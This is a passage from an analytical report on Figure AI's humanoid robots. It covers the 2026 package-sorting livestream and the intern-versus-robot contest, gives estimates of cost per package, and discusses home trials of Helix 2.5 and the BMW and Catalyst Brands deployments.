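The time per package fell from 4.05 seconds in the 2025 tests to about 2.9 seconds in the livestream. Figure has not published a barcode success rate for the livestream. During the run, Adcock gave Bloomberg a goal of 90%, which is odd because Figure had announced a rate of about 95% a year earlier.

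The simplest explanation is that Figure had made the robots faster, which made them less accurate. Patting a bag flat and turning a box again to look for its label both take time. Other possible explanations are Figure 03's hands and cameras, which differ from Figure 02's, and a harder mix of packages. Bloomberg also paraphrased Adcock as talking about success "when packages flip for barcode scanning", which might refer only to packages that arrive with the label in the wrong position. Those would have a lower success rate than packages overall.

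Viewers' observations are consistent with a loss of accuracy but don't prove one. In 2025 Figure said its robots handled bags as reliably as boxes, but Timm saw more errors with boxes on the livestream. If the robots had become worse with boxes than with bags by 2026, a change in how they handled boxes may have been the cause. A rigid box can come to rest on any of six sides, while a flat bag effectively has only two.

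Even with lower accuracy, the newer robots may have done more useful work. At 2.9 seconds per package, they would have needed a success rate of only about 66% to match the 818 correct placements an hour of the faster 2025 version. At Adcock's goal of 90%, they would make about 1,120 correct placements an hour and about 125 wrong ones. The newer robot might suit a hub that can recirculate the misplaced packages cheaply, but a hub that has to pay a person to correct each label might do better with the slower 2025 version.

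### How far outside evidence agrees

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, is the closest thing to an independent assessment of the 2025 sorting system. Rivière and Denain used a one-hour uncut video from Figure and judged the robot over 95% reliable, adding that it occasionally struggled but recovered. This supports Figure's accuracy claim, although they relied on the company's footage and did not test a robot themselves. But they estimated that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. At around four seconds per package for the robot, this implies that a worker takes about one second, three times as fast as the pace Figure attributes to a person.

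Rivière and Denain rated package sorting "validated in lab", one step below a pilot. They considered the robot good enough for limited real-world use but knew of no deployment. They had also seen no evidence that the skill carried over to other types or sizes of package, and they advised readers not to assume that it does unless a company explicitly demonstrates it.

Some of Figure's broader findings match other groups' results. Figure built Helix by taking a model already trained on other data (a pretrained model) and teaching it robot movements. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison of a pretrained robot model with separate models for each task. Over 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model did as well as the separate models or better on nearly every task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported using under nine hours of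 task-specific data for most of a set of difficult household challenges, close to the eight hours Figure had when it began sorting. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, so a few hours of examples may be enough to demonstrate a skill but not to make it reliable.

These results don't test Figure's claims about visual memory, force feedback or faster playback. Figure measured those effects on its own robots, using its own packages and definitions. Outside engineers would need the software and a robot to repeat the experiments, and Figure has a commercial reason to keep the software private.

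Other developers agree that moving to a new place is harder than learning the task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, the biggest challenge in robotics. *RDT2*, a paper on a robot model presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on. The model draws on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations, collected with a hand-held device that people can take into many buildings without bringing a robot. Figure, which was teaching one skill for one belt, used 60 hours of sorting.

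### What the home trials say about unfamiliar places

Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that the network architecture used for sorting packages also learned to fold towels without any changes, given new training data. Earlier, a few extra demonstrations had been enough to teach a sorting robot to hand a package to a person who held out a hand. Adding a skill therefore doesn't always require new software. But the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that Helix 02 still learned from data collected where it would work, including for sorting, and that a robot that had learned one production line often needed new data for the next.

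Figure announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026) wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. They had already learned these chores from demonstrations in other places, so only the homes and objects were new to them.

The software's general training came from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. Index continues the shift away from teleoperation that Figure began with *Project Go-Big*, which used first-person video. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Index grows by 60 hours, the size of Figure's largest 2025 sorting set, in under two minutes.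 But recordings of people contain no robot commands, and Figure still had to train a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore.

The trials were stricter than anything Figure had published about sorting. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, 박 (2026) reports that the company kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task-specific training data and used one fixed version of the software per chore in all 30 homes. A robot earned no credit for finishing part of a chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind. Figure ran the same trials with an otherwise identical version without the Index training.

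| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the top, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

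The difference is far too large to be due to chance. With 420 trials, the margin of error on the 56% is about five percentage points, or somewhat more because the robots made several attempts in each home. The two versions differed only in the Index training, so that training very probably caused the improvement.

Two competitors were unimpressed, 极客公园 reported. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, which is also developing a home robot, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that the robots had failed nearly half the time. Sunday's own system had folded 778 of 785 garments. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, said the numbers proved that imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that does should work in a new place every time.

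Zhao is right that a 56% success rate is too low for a robot left alone in a home, but the robots' success rate per item would be higher. If each toy has the same chance of ending up in the basket and failures are independent, a 40% chance of putting away about 14 toys without a mistake corresponds to a success rate of 94% per toy, since 0.94^14 is about 0.4. The rate per toy would be lower if the failures were concentrated in a few difficult homes. By the same calculation, 62% for four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel, still well short of Sunday's 99% per garment.

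Figure's most accurate sorting robot of 2025 placed 94.4% of labels correctly. If it had to place 14 packages in a row without an error, it would succeed only about 45% of the time, not much more often than the robots tidying toys in strangers' homes. Parcel hubs don't require unbroken runs of 14, so the same error rate matters less in sorting than in tidying.

Ensslen's standard is too strict to separate generalisation from reliability. If a robot fails as often in familiar places as in new ones, it has a reliability problem, and the new places need not be the cause. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unseen homes as Helix 02 had at a single known site, with half as much task-specific data. This suggests that unfamiliar rooms were not the main cause of the failures. A better test would have compared Helix 2.5's success rate in the new homes with its rate in a home it had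 trained in.

The conditions were also fairly easy. The writer for 极客公园 thought the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. The time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three per towel, and folding four towels in Figure's video took over five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). That pace is acceptable in an empty house but too slow for a belt where packages arrive every three seconds.

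Figure expects more data to bring further improvement. It trained versions on one, two, four and eight times a starting amount of Index data, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The company predicted the largest version's result almost exactly from those of the three smaller ones. But a smaller prediction error does not necessarily mean the robot will finish more chores, and Figure reported success rates only for full Index training and for none. Another doubling might therefore raise the 56% success rate substantially or hardly at all.

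For sorting, a robot that needs retraining at every site may still be worth buying. Rivière and Denain note that some warehouses don't need a robot's skills to transfer, because operators can design the surroundings around the robot and keep them stable. If 60 hours of demonstrations were enough for each new belt, one operator could record them in about a week and a half. That would be a small expense for a large hub, but a much larger one for a company that hoped to move its robots between jobs every few hours. Figure's published sorting tests do not include a second site, so the cost of such a move is still unknown.

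## The robots against a person and against sorting machines: speed and cost

### The ten-hour contest

On 17 May, the fifth day of the livestream, Figure had one of its interns, Aimé Gérard, compete against its robots at the same job for ten hours. Gérard worked alone, while the robots took turns. Gérard placed 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, a difference of 1.5%, according to ProPakistani's *human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026).

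Figure gave the average times as 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots. Both are the full ten hours divided by the score:

36,000 seconds ÷ 12,924 = 2.79

36,000 seconds ÷ 12,732 = 2.83

Gérard's average therefore includes the time he spent away from the belt. He received meal breaks and paid rest breaks under California labor law, as BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI's Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest* reported, but no published account gives their lengths. The legal minimum for a ten-hour shift is 50 minutes. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Meal periods* requires a meal break of at least 30 minutes in a shift of more than five hours, and a second one only in a shift of more than ten. The department's *Rest Periods* adds ten paid minutes for every four hours worked "or major fraction" of four hours. A court ruling quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's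 *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, puts the total rest at 20 minutes for shifts of more than six and up to ten hours.

If Gérard took exactly the minimum, he worked for 33,000 seconds:

33,000 seconds ÷ 12,924 = 2.55

At that pace he placed about 1,410 packages an hour while at the belt, 11% more than the robots' 1,273. Each additional ten minutes away would cut his working time per package by another 0.05 seconds.

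The breaks also explain why the lead changed hands. The robots went ahead around the fifth hour, after Gérard went to the bathroom. His meal break was also due by about then. In 30 minutes away he would have missed sorting about 700 packages, slightly more than the lead his faster pace could have given him after five hours of uninterrupted work. He then caught up, although ForkLog reported that he slowed as he tired. His final lead equaled about eight minutes of work, so he would probably have lost if he had taken one more ten-minute break.

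### What one volunteer can show

The result is good evidence that the robots can work at roughly the speed of a fit, motivated beginner. Two years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected a humanoid to come that close over a full shift. The result is much weaker evidence about how the robots compare with warehouse workers, because Gérard was one person on one day, and sorting packages wasn't his job. A practised sorter who took two seconds per package and the same breaks would have placed 16,500, beating the robots by 30%. Gérard was much slower than the one second per package that the Epoch AI estimate implies for an average worker. Either the estimate overstates workers' speed or it describes workers who don't have to turn every label towards the scanner.

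His pace may also be too fast for a person to keep up every day. Adcock wrote, with a laughing emoji, that Gérard had called his left forearm "basically broken", and BeInCrypto also mentioned blisters. Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* took the joke literally and said he finished the shift with a broken forearm. No other published account suggests a fracture. Even so, a sore arm after nearly 13,000 repetitions is a reason not to treat his score as a normal day's output.

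Accuracy could matter far more than the difference in speed, but Figure published no error count for either side. If the robots met Adcock's goal of turning 90% of barcodes towards the scanner, they placed about 11,460 packages correctly, and Gérard needed only 89% accuracy to match them. At 98% he would have been ahead by more than 10%. If he hurried and misplaced a larger share of labels than the robots did, he could have lost on correct placements. Figure made the robots, employed the volunteer and kept the score, so an outside referee with a scanner log would have made the contest much more informative. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* calls the contest a "concrete benchmark", which is fair for speed but not for accuracy.

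After the contest Adcock said, "This is the last time a human will ever win." Imperatrice (2026) uses the line in French as its title, *« C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera »*. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, and no rematch had come to light by early December 2026, when Modern Robotics & A.I. profiled Adcock. The profile describes a different kind of public challenge, in which Adcock answered Elon Musk's doubts about staged demonstrations with a video of a robot finding an apple.

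Figure's progress makes the prediction plausible for contests against beginners. The robots' time per package fell by 30% between the 2025 tests and the contest, and a further 10% cut would bring them to Gérard's working pace. But they might need to improve much more to beat a professional.

A longer contest would have favored the robots, since no person can work for 24 hours, but warehouses employ people in shifts. Three people working eight hours each at Gérard's pace, with 50 minutes of breaks per shift, would place about 30,300 packages a day. The robots averaged about 29,950 a day over the whole livestream. Their endurance gives them no clear advantage in output over a staffed belt, so the argument for buying them has to depend on cost.

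### What a robot costs per hour

Figure has not published a price for Figure 03. Sacra estimates that the company charges about $1,000 per robot per month, including maintenance, software updates and support. A month has about 730 hours, so each robot costs $1.37 an hour at that rate. If three robots share a belt, the buyer pays $4.11 for each hour of sorting.

Other published prices are for different machines and different kinds of work:

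- 1X sells its home robot, Neo, for $20,000 or rents it out for $499 a month, according to Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*. The rent adds up to the purchase price after 40 months.
- Basic humanoids from Unitree and other Chinese makers cost less than $10,000, by Sacra's account.
- Live in the Future puts Boston Dynamics' Atlas at $140,000 to $150,000 and Tesla's target for Optimus at $20,000 to $30,000. For Figure 03, it assumes $100,000.

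A cheap robot saves money at a sorting belt only if it can do the work, and neither Neo nor the basic Chinese models have a record comparable to Figure's 200 hours. Adcock has said that Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, as Koetsier reported, but without a price for either robot, a buyer can't work out what Figure 03 costs. The price a customer pays also differs from the cost of building the robot. Figure has the money to rent robots out at a loss for a while to win customers.

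Estimates of a robot's hourly cost differ far more than purchase prices do. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, says a multitrillion-dollar market depends on the answer. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, contrasts the widely quoted $2 with a public filing that implies about $51 an hour for a robot working a single shift. Much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. At $51 an hour, a robot working at the livestream's pace would cost 4.1 cents per package, more than twice the cost of a person, even if it needed no spare robots and no attendant.

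### Working out the cost per package

A hub that wants to compare robots with people has to add the robots, the people who look after them and the errors, then divide by output:

cost per package = (R × c + w ÷ S + e) ÷ P

R is the number of robots per station, and c is the hourly cost of each robot. An attendant costs w per hour and looks after S stations, so the attendant's cost per station is w ÷ S. The hourly cost of errors is e, and the number of packages per hour is P.

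The livestream gives R = 3 and P = 1,248. Two robots might be enough if they charge quickly, but one robot more or less makes little difference at Sacra's fee. Live in the Future takes PayScale's 2026 average of $17.38 an hour for package handlers with sorting skills and adds 30% for benefits, payroll taxes and insurance. This comparison uses the resulting $22.59 an hour for both the sorter and the attendant.

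The cost of errors needs two assumptions. Suppose 5% of labels end up in the wrong position, about the rate in Figure's 2025 tests, and a worker spends ten seconds putting each one right. Each error then costs 6.3 cents, and a station's 62 errors an hour cost $3.92. If one attendant can cover ten stations, the sum is

(3 × $1.37 + $22.59 ÷ 10 + $3.92) ÷ 1,248 = 0.82 cents per package

A person who sorted at Gérard's average speed, was paid for all ten hours and made no mistakes would cost 1.75 cents per package. The robots cost less than half as much in this case, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows costs per hour of scheduled work, with one assumption changed at a time.

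| Change | Robots | Attendant | Errors | Cents per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.11 | $2.26 | $3.92 | 0.82 |
| Robots work 80% of scheduled time | $4.11 | $2.26 | $3.13 | 0.95 |
| 10% of labels wrong | $4.11 | $2.26 | $7.83 | 1.14 |
| Attendant covers two stations | $4.11 | $11.30 | $3.92 | 1.55 |
| Attendant covers one station | $4.11 | $22.59 | $3.92 | 2.45 |
| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | $17.31 | $2.26 | $3.92 | 1.88 |
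| Robots bought for $100,000, lasting three years | $13.36 | $2.26 | $3.92 | 1.57 |
| Robots bought for $100,000, lasting one year | $36.19 | $2.26 | $3.92 | 3.40 |
| A person at Gérard's average | | | | 1.75 |

(The costs of the purchased robots include Live in the Future's allowances for electricity and maintenance.)

At Sacra's fee, the total cost depends most on how many stations each attendant covers. The robots cost so little that a fall in uptime to 80% adds only 0.13 cents. An attendant at every station triples the total and makes the robots more expensive than the person they replaced. To break even, each attendant has to cover at least 1.6 stations, which in practice means two. The "nanny" that AgiBot's co-founder warned about would cost a buyer five times as much as the three robots.

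An attendant might well earn more than a sorter. In November Figure was advertising for an overnight coordinator in Santa Clara at $40 to $45 an hour, according to International Business Times' *Many Workers Fear Robots Will Replace Them* (2026). The coordinator assigns tasks to human operators, deals with technical failures and decides whether work can continue when a robot breaks down. Figure asks for at least three years of leadership experience and Santa Clara is an expensive area, so a customer's ordinary attendants would probably earn less. With 30% added, the middle of the range comes to about $55 an hour, and an attendant on that pay would have to cover four stations for the robots to break even. The advertisement also suggests that Figure still expects to need people beside its robots at night, although some of the operators may be there to record training data.

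The next factor is the number of hours worked. A rented robot costs the same whether it sorts all week or for 40 hours, so a hub that sorts for one shift a day pays more than four times as much per hour of work, which alone cancels the saving. Two moderately bad assumptions together, a single shift and one attendant for every two stations, raise the cost to 2.6 cents, 50% more than for a person.

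How long a robot lasts matters a great deal to a customer who buys it, and it affects whether the maker can afford to rent robots out at a fixed fee. It hardly matters to a customer who rents at that fee, because the maker bears the risk. If three robots share a station around the clock for three years, each has to sort for 8,760 hours. The robots on the livestream each sorted for 40 to 67 hours. At a price of $100,000, robots that wore out after a year would cost twice as much per package as the person, and robots that lasted three years would cost only about 10% less than the person.

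Sacra's fee estimate could be far too low. Elsewhere in the same article, Live in the Future assumes that Figure might earn $50,000 a year from each robot, more than four times Sacra's estimate. At that price, a station would cost 1.87 cents per package, slightly more than the person. With the other assumptions unchanged, a hub could pay up to about $3,800 per robot per month before the station cost more than the person. If each attendant could cover only two stations, that limit would fall to about $1,600.

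Live in the Future calculated a cost of 1.07 cents per package for the robots and 1.63 for people, a saving of 34%. The calculation leaves out attendants and the cost of errors, and both omissions favor the robots. It also understates the cost of people, because the article adds 30% to the wage for benefits but then uses the bare $17.38 an hour for its human crew. Correcting this would raise the cost of people to about 2.1 cents and the saving to about 50%, but adding one attendant per station would then eliminate the saving.

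People may also work more slowly than Gérard did. At 1,000 packages an hour, a sorter paid $22.59 an hour costs 2.3 cents per package, and robots with one attendant per station nearly break even. Higher wages make robots more competitive, but they also raise the cost of attendants and of correcting errors, which offsets part of the gain.

Figure could settle most of this by disclosing the rental fee, how long a robot lasts, how often one needs a technician, how many robots an attendant can look after, and the barcode success rate at the livestream's speed. It also has not disclosed the cost of installing a station and connecting it to a hub's software, which would add to every total in the table. Modern Robotics & A.I. noted in December that Figure had published few deployment numbers.

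### The machines a hub could buy instead

The comparison with a person assumes that someone has to pick up every package and turn it over. Many hubs can avoid one or both steps.

Packages have to be turned only because the scanner in Figure's demonstration sits under the belt. A scan tunnel has cameras above the belt and on both sides, and can read the underside through a gap between two belts, so a package can enter with its label facing almost any way. Installing one would remove most of the errors that cost $3.92 an hour in the example, and would spare a human sorter the slowest part of the job. It would not help with a label folded into the crease of a soft bag, which a person or machine would still have to flatten.

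An automatic package separator, or singulator, takes over the picking. Cameras track the packages as they arrive in a heap, and a bed of short belts running at different speeds pulls them apart into a single line. Its output depends on the speed of the line and the distance between packages:

packages per hour = 3,600 × speed ÷ spacing

A sorting machine that runs at 1.5 metres per second with one package per metre handles 5,400 packages an hour, the same as 4.3 of Figure's stations. A hub would need 13 humanoids to match that rate. Overlapping flat bags are harder for the machine to separate, so some packages have to go round again or be sent to a person.

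Whether humanoids or sorting machines are cheaper depends largely on volume. On the favorable assumptions in the first row of the table, 4.3 humanoid stations running all year would cost about $390,000. For a hub with enough packages to keep them busy, a separator and scan tunnel would be the better purchase if they cost less than that per year, including maintenance and staff. For a hub that needed only one station's output, the same machinery would have to cost less than about $90,000 a year, and the hub might not have the floor space for it.

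Fixed robot arms are the closest substitute for a humanoid because they also pick packages out of a heap one at a time. They run on mains power, so a station needs no spare robots waiting on chargers. They also have no legs to maintain and can't fall over. A two-arm cell like those Dexterity sells could match the livestream's rate if each arm placed a package every 5.8 seconds, half the pace of Figure's robot. The cell doesn't have to look for labels the way a person does, because an arm can hold each package in front of several cameras on the way to the belt, or the cell can feed a scan tunnel. For one belt that will stay in the same place for years, the humanoid's legs seem to add little.

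The case for a humanoid is stronger where the work will change. Suppose a separator and scan tunnel cost $1 million to install. Spread over ten years, that is $100,000 a year, much less than humanoids would cost for the same work. If the hub's lease or its main customer's contract ends after two years and the machinery can't be moved, the cost is $500,000 a year, and humanoids are cheaper. The operator could move rented robots to another building or return them to the maker. It could also use them at a belt that has only a scanner underneath, or rent them for a few weeks before Christmas.

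A robot that can do a second job would also solve the problem of the single shift. If three robots sorted packages for eight hours on weekdays and did other useful work for the remaining sixteen, sorting would account for only a third of their rent on those days. The cost in the table would fall from 1.88 to about 0.96 cents per package. Training for a new task needn't be expensive. The 60 hours of demonstrations used in Figure's largest 2025 sorting test would cost about $1,400 in wages at the sorter's rate, plus the engineers' time. But each new job also needs its own attendants and has its own errors, and the robots would have to do it well enough for someone to pay for it. Figure's robots stayed at one belt for all 200 hours, and conventional machines are hardest to beat at that kind of work.

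## Figure's robots at customers' sites, and its deployment plans

Figure has publicly named two customers for its humanoids, the carmaker BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands. Only the BMW work has published totals, and those are for the previous model, Figure 02.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

Figure announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024. They planned to proceed in stages, each tied to a milestone, and did not disclose the contract's price or length, Fortune reported in 2025. The first trial of Figure 02 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, lasted several weeks, according to BMW Group. A much longer trial ended in 2025.

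The robot, Figure 02, worked in the body shop, where welding machines join sheet-metal parts. It took over a worker's usual job of moving the parts from racks or bins to a fixture, which holds them in position for welding. It had about two seconds to place each part to within five millimetres, without knocking it against anything. BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) reported that the work cycle had to become four minutes shorter to meet production standards. If the standard was the 84 seconds that Figure later published, the robot's cycle initially took nearly four times as long as it should have.

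Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars during what the company calls an 11-month deployment.

90,000 parts ÷ 1,250 hours = 72 parts per hour

Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, the same as the number of cars. The robots therefore seem to have loaded one set of three parts per car. That is real production work, but a much smaller share of building a car than the headline might suggest.

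The 1,250 hours are also fewer than 11 months of daily work would imply. Figure reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and 1,250 hours would fill only 125 of those, or 25 weeks. Eleven months contain about 240 weekdays, so the robots averaged 5.2 hours per weekday. Figure's numbers are consistent if the robots worked full shifts for about six months and spent the other five mostly on testing and practice. Figure's mention of "six months of daily runtime" supports this explanation.

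Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that there were two robots. If they shared the hours equally, each worked for about 625 hours, roughly ten times as long as each robot on the livestream. The BMW trial is therefore better evidence of how the hardware wears, although Figure reports only "minimal hardware failures", without a count.

The forearm failed most often. Figure had packed three joints' worth of movement into a small space there that was hard to keep cool. A circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, over cables that had to flex as the robot moved. In Figure 03, the company eliminated the board and the flexing cables by connecting the wrist motors directly to the main computer. This should mean fewer failures, but the livestream was too short to test that.

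The BMW job also used the robots' legs more than sorting does. Figure estimates that the robots took over 1.2 million steps, or about 40 per cycle, walking between the parts and the fixture. A fixed arm could do the job only if BMW brought the parts within its reach.

### Targets without results

Figure set targets for speed, accuracy and human help before the trial. The heise online article *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* lists the same targets. Neither Figure's account nor the article gives the values the robots achieved.

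| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Full cycle, including welding | 84 seconds | None, but the totals imply an average of 150 seconds |
| Loading time | 37 seconds | None |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | Over 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | None |

The average of 150 seconds per cycle is 1,250 hours divided by 30,000 cycles. At 84 seconds per cycle, the robots could have loaded about 161,000 parts in the same time, so their output was only 56% of what the target allowed. They may have been too slow, or they may have spent much of their runtime waiting, because a robot can't load the next set until the welders have finished with the last one, and a stoppage anywhere on the line would hold it up. BMW could settle this by publishing the robot's loading times.

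In November 2024 Figure advertised up to 1,000 placements a day. Adcock predicted that the number would "only improve". The final totals average 720 placements per ten-hour shift, but the robots did not necessarily get worse, because 1,000 was a maximum and 720 is an average.

The accuracy target was much higher than any accuracy Figure has reported for sorting. To place three parts correctly in 99% of cycles, a robot has to place each one correctly about 99.7% of the time. At 94.4% accuracy, the most accurate sorting robot of 2025 would have placed all three correctly in only 84% of cycles. Mistakes are also more serious than in sorting, because a badly seated part can spoil a weld or stop the line, while a package with its label on the side can go round again.

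Even a 99% success rate would allow about two bad cycles in a shift of 240. Unless the robot could fix its own mistakes, someone would presumably have to correct them, and the robot would miss the target of zero interventions. Figure says "every intervention logged" helped it design the next robot, so interventions did occur and the company has a record of them. If there had been none in 125 shifts, the rule of three would have put the intervention rate below one every 42 shifts with 95% confidence. That result would have been more useful to other manufacturers than the number of cars.

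BMW has vouched for the trial in general terms. In a BMW press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka reports that Figure 02 supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months, and describes the work as safe, precise and repeatable under real production conditions. The customer's confirmation is useful, but BMW gives no error rate or cost either, and a plant executive quoted in the release calls the work a pilot.

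It's also unclear whether Figure 03 took over the sheet-metal loading after the robots went back to Figure's headquarters. Neither company has announced that it did, so the longest published run of Figure's robots in a customer's plant did not visibly turn into a permanent job. If the robots had been cheaper than people at this task, BMW would have had a good reason to keep some. But their removal doesn't prove they were too expensive, since Figure was retiring the whole model and both companies may have learned what they wanted to.

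### The argument over the "fleet"

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that BMW was Figure's first commercial customer and that "a fleet of robots" was "performing end-to-end operations" there. But a BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, told Fortune that only one Figure robot operated at any given time, and that it was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. The practice continued until some time in March. Fortune reported in April that the robot had moved into live production, still on its own and doing the same job.

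Wilson would not say whether BMW had one robot or several taking turns, so Adcock may have meant two or more. Assembly Magazine's later count of two fits that, as does a video Adcock posted around the start of April, which showed a second robot standing idle beside the working one. Two robots are few to call a "fleet", but that is a question of wording.

The phrase "end-to-end operations" is harder to defend. The robot did one step in one part of the plant, and in February it wasn't yet doing that step for cars BMW was building. Adcock told a conference in early March that the robots were "running everyday", which could have been true of practice sessions. A reader who knew about the commercial agreement would naturally have taken him to mean production.

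Neither Adcock nor Figure answered Fortune's questions before publication. The totals that Figure released in November 2025 show that the robots went on to do substantial production work, so the article's suggestion that the workforce "may be as much hype as reality" was less true by the end of the year than in April. But the totals don't support the February claim. The 11-month deployment had ended by late November, when Assembly Magazine covered it, so it must have begun by late December 2024. For at least two of those months, by BMW's account, the robot was only practising.

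The episode affects how much weight to give Figure's other announcements. Adcock was describing a real project at a customer's plant, but he described as current work that the robots would do only weeks or months later, and on a smaller scale than he said. Figure's claims about customers it hasn't named could be inaccurate in the same way, and outsiders can't check those claims with the customers.

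### Figure 03 at BMW: putting parts in order

Figure's robots returned to Spartanburg in June 2026, this time to the assembly and logistics building known as Hall 52. Their new task is sequencing, which means arranging parts in the order in which the cars will arrive on the assembly line. Cars on one line differ in color, equipment and model variant, so each station may need a different version of a part for each car. The parts come unsorted in large containers, and Figure 03 picks them out and puts them into the slots of a trolley. An automated tugger train or a smaller transport robot then takes the trolley to the line.

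Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains why the company considers this harder than loading sheet metal. Parts may have shifted or turned in transit, or lie partly hidden under others, so the robot can't repeat a fixed movement. It has to hold thin-walled parts with both hands while moving its feet and keeping its balance, then fit each part into the correct slot. It has to handle the parts carefully, but also use enough force to pull a heavy metal cart on casters.

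Mistakes are also harder to undo than at the sorting belt. If the next two cars need a black and then a grey trim panel, and the robot swaps them, both workers' next parts are wrong, and someone has to notice and fetch the right ones while the line is moving. This problem didn't arise in Figure's livestream, because the robots could take the packages in any order. Figure hasn't explained whether Helix 02 recognises which version of a part it is holding, or whether a person or BMW's software tells the robot where each one goes.

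The company argues that fixed automation and six-axis robot arms can't do this job. That may be right for an arm bolted to the floor, which can't pull a cart down the line. It's a weaker argument for legs, since a two-armed robot on wheels could also move along a row of containers and pull a cart across a flat factory floor. BMW makes a narrower case for humanoids, which it sees as a complement to its existing automation, particularly for monotonous, physically demanding or dangerous jobs.

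Figure and BMW describe the project's status differently. Figure calls it a "first demonstration" but concludes that its software can "master" tasks that have held up manufacturing logistics for generations. BMW told the trade publication Automotive Logistics (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*) that it was validating the application and gathering operational experience, and it declined to name a target number of robots. BMW considers the task scalable in principle because sequencing is common in car plants. These descriptions are consistent with a pilot. No published source reports the hours worked, parts handled, errors or interventions, or whether BMW pays.

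Automotive Logistics also reports a plan for two robots to share the job, instead of the livestream's three. This would work only if charging takes no longer than the four to five hours that a robot runs. BMW's safety experts are involved early, according to the same report, in questions such as how much clearance the workstation needs. Clearance matters because a robot that has to keep its distance from people loses some of the advantage of fitting into spaces built for them.

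The second project is nevertheless a good sign for Figure, because BMW chose to continue with a harder task after seeing the 2025 logs, including records of interventions that outsiders haven't seen. But a carmaker can afford to run a pilot just to learn from it, so the decision shows interest in the technology more than satisfaction with its cost.

### Catalyst Brands

Figure announced its agreement with Catalyst Brands on 26 May 2026, five days after the livestream ended. Catalyst owns the American retail chains JCPenney, Aéropostale and Brooks Brothers. Figure described the agreement as commercial and said its humanoids would join Catalyst's distribution network, starting with a logistics centre in Reno, Nevada. The company said the robots would take over "physically demanding tasks" there and employees would move to higher-value work.

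The announcement doesn't give the price, the start date, the length of the agreement, the number of robots or the tasks they will do. They might place packages on a belt, as on the livestream, or do something Figure has never shown, such as unloading trailers. Robotics & Automation News covered the agreement using Figure's statement and added no terms.

Figure claims that Catalyst can deploy the robots across its brands "instantly" and that no other type of robot can do this. Figure has published nothing about its warehouse work that supports the first claim, and 极客公园 reported that Helix 02 often needed new data even for another production line. Figure may be making the much smaller claim that a robot trained in one Catalyst building could work in another with the same layout and equipment.

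The investment company Brookfield holds stakes in both Figure and Catalyst, which Figure presents as an advantage. It may well be one for Catalyst, since a shared owner can arrange introductions and see more of the robots' records than an ordinary buyer could. But it makes the agreement weaker evidence of demand than one with an unconnected retailer would be, because Brookfield gains if a new customer makes Figure look more valuable, even if the robots save Catalyst little or nothing. Nobody has suggested that Brookfield pushed Catalyst into the agreement, and a renewal after a year of work in Reno would largely remove the doubt.

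More than six months later, there is still no public sign that the robots have started. In early December Modern Robotics & A.I. listed Catalyst as a customer but described no work there. A shortage of robots is unlikely to be the reason, because Figure had built more than 350 by April. Catalyst may be preparing the site, or the robots may already be working there unannounced. However, Figure usually publicises its robots' work and would probably film a start in Reno.

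### UPS and the unnamed customer

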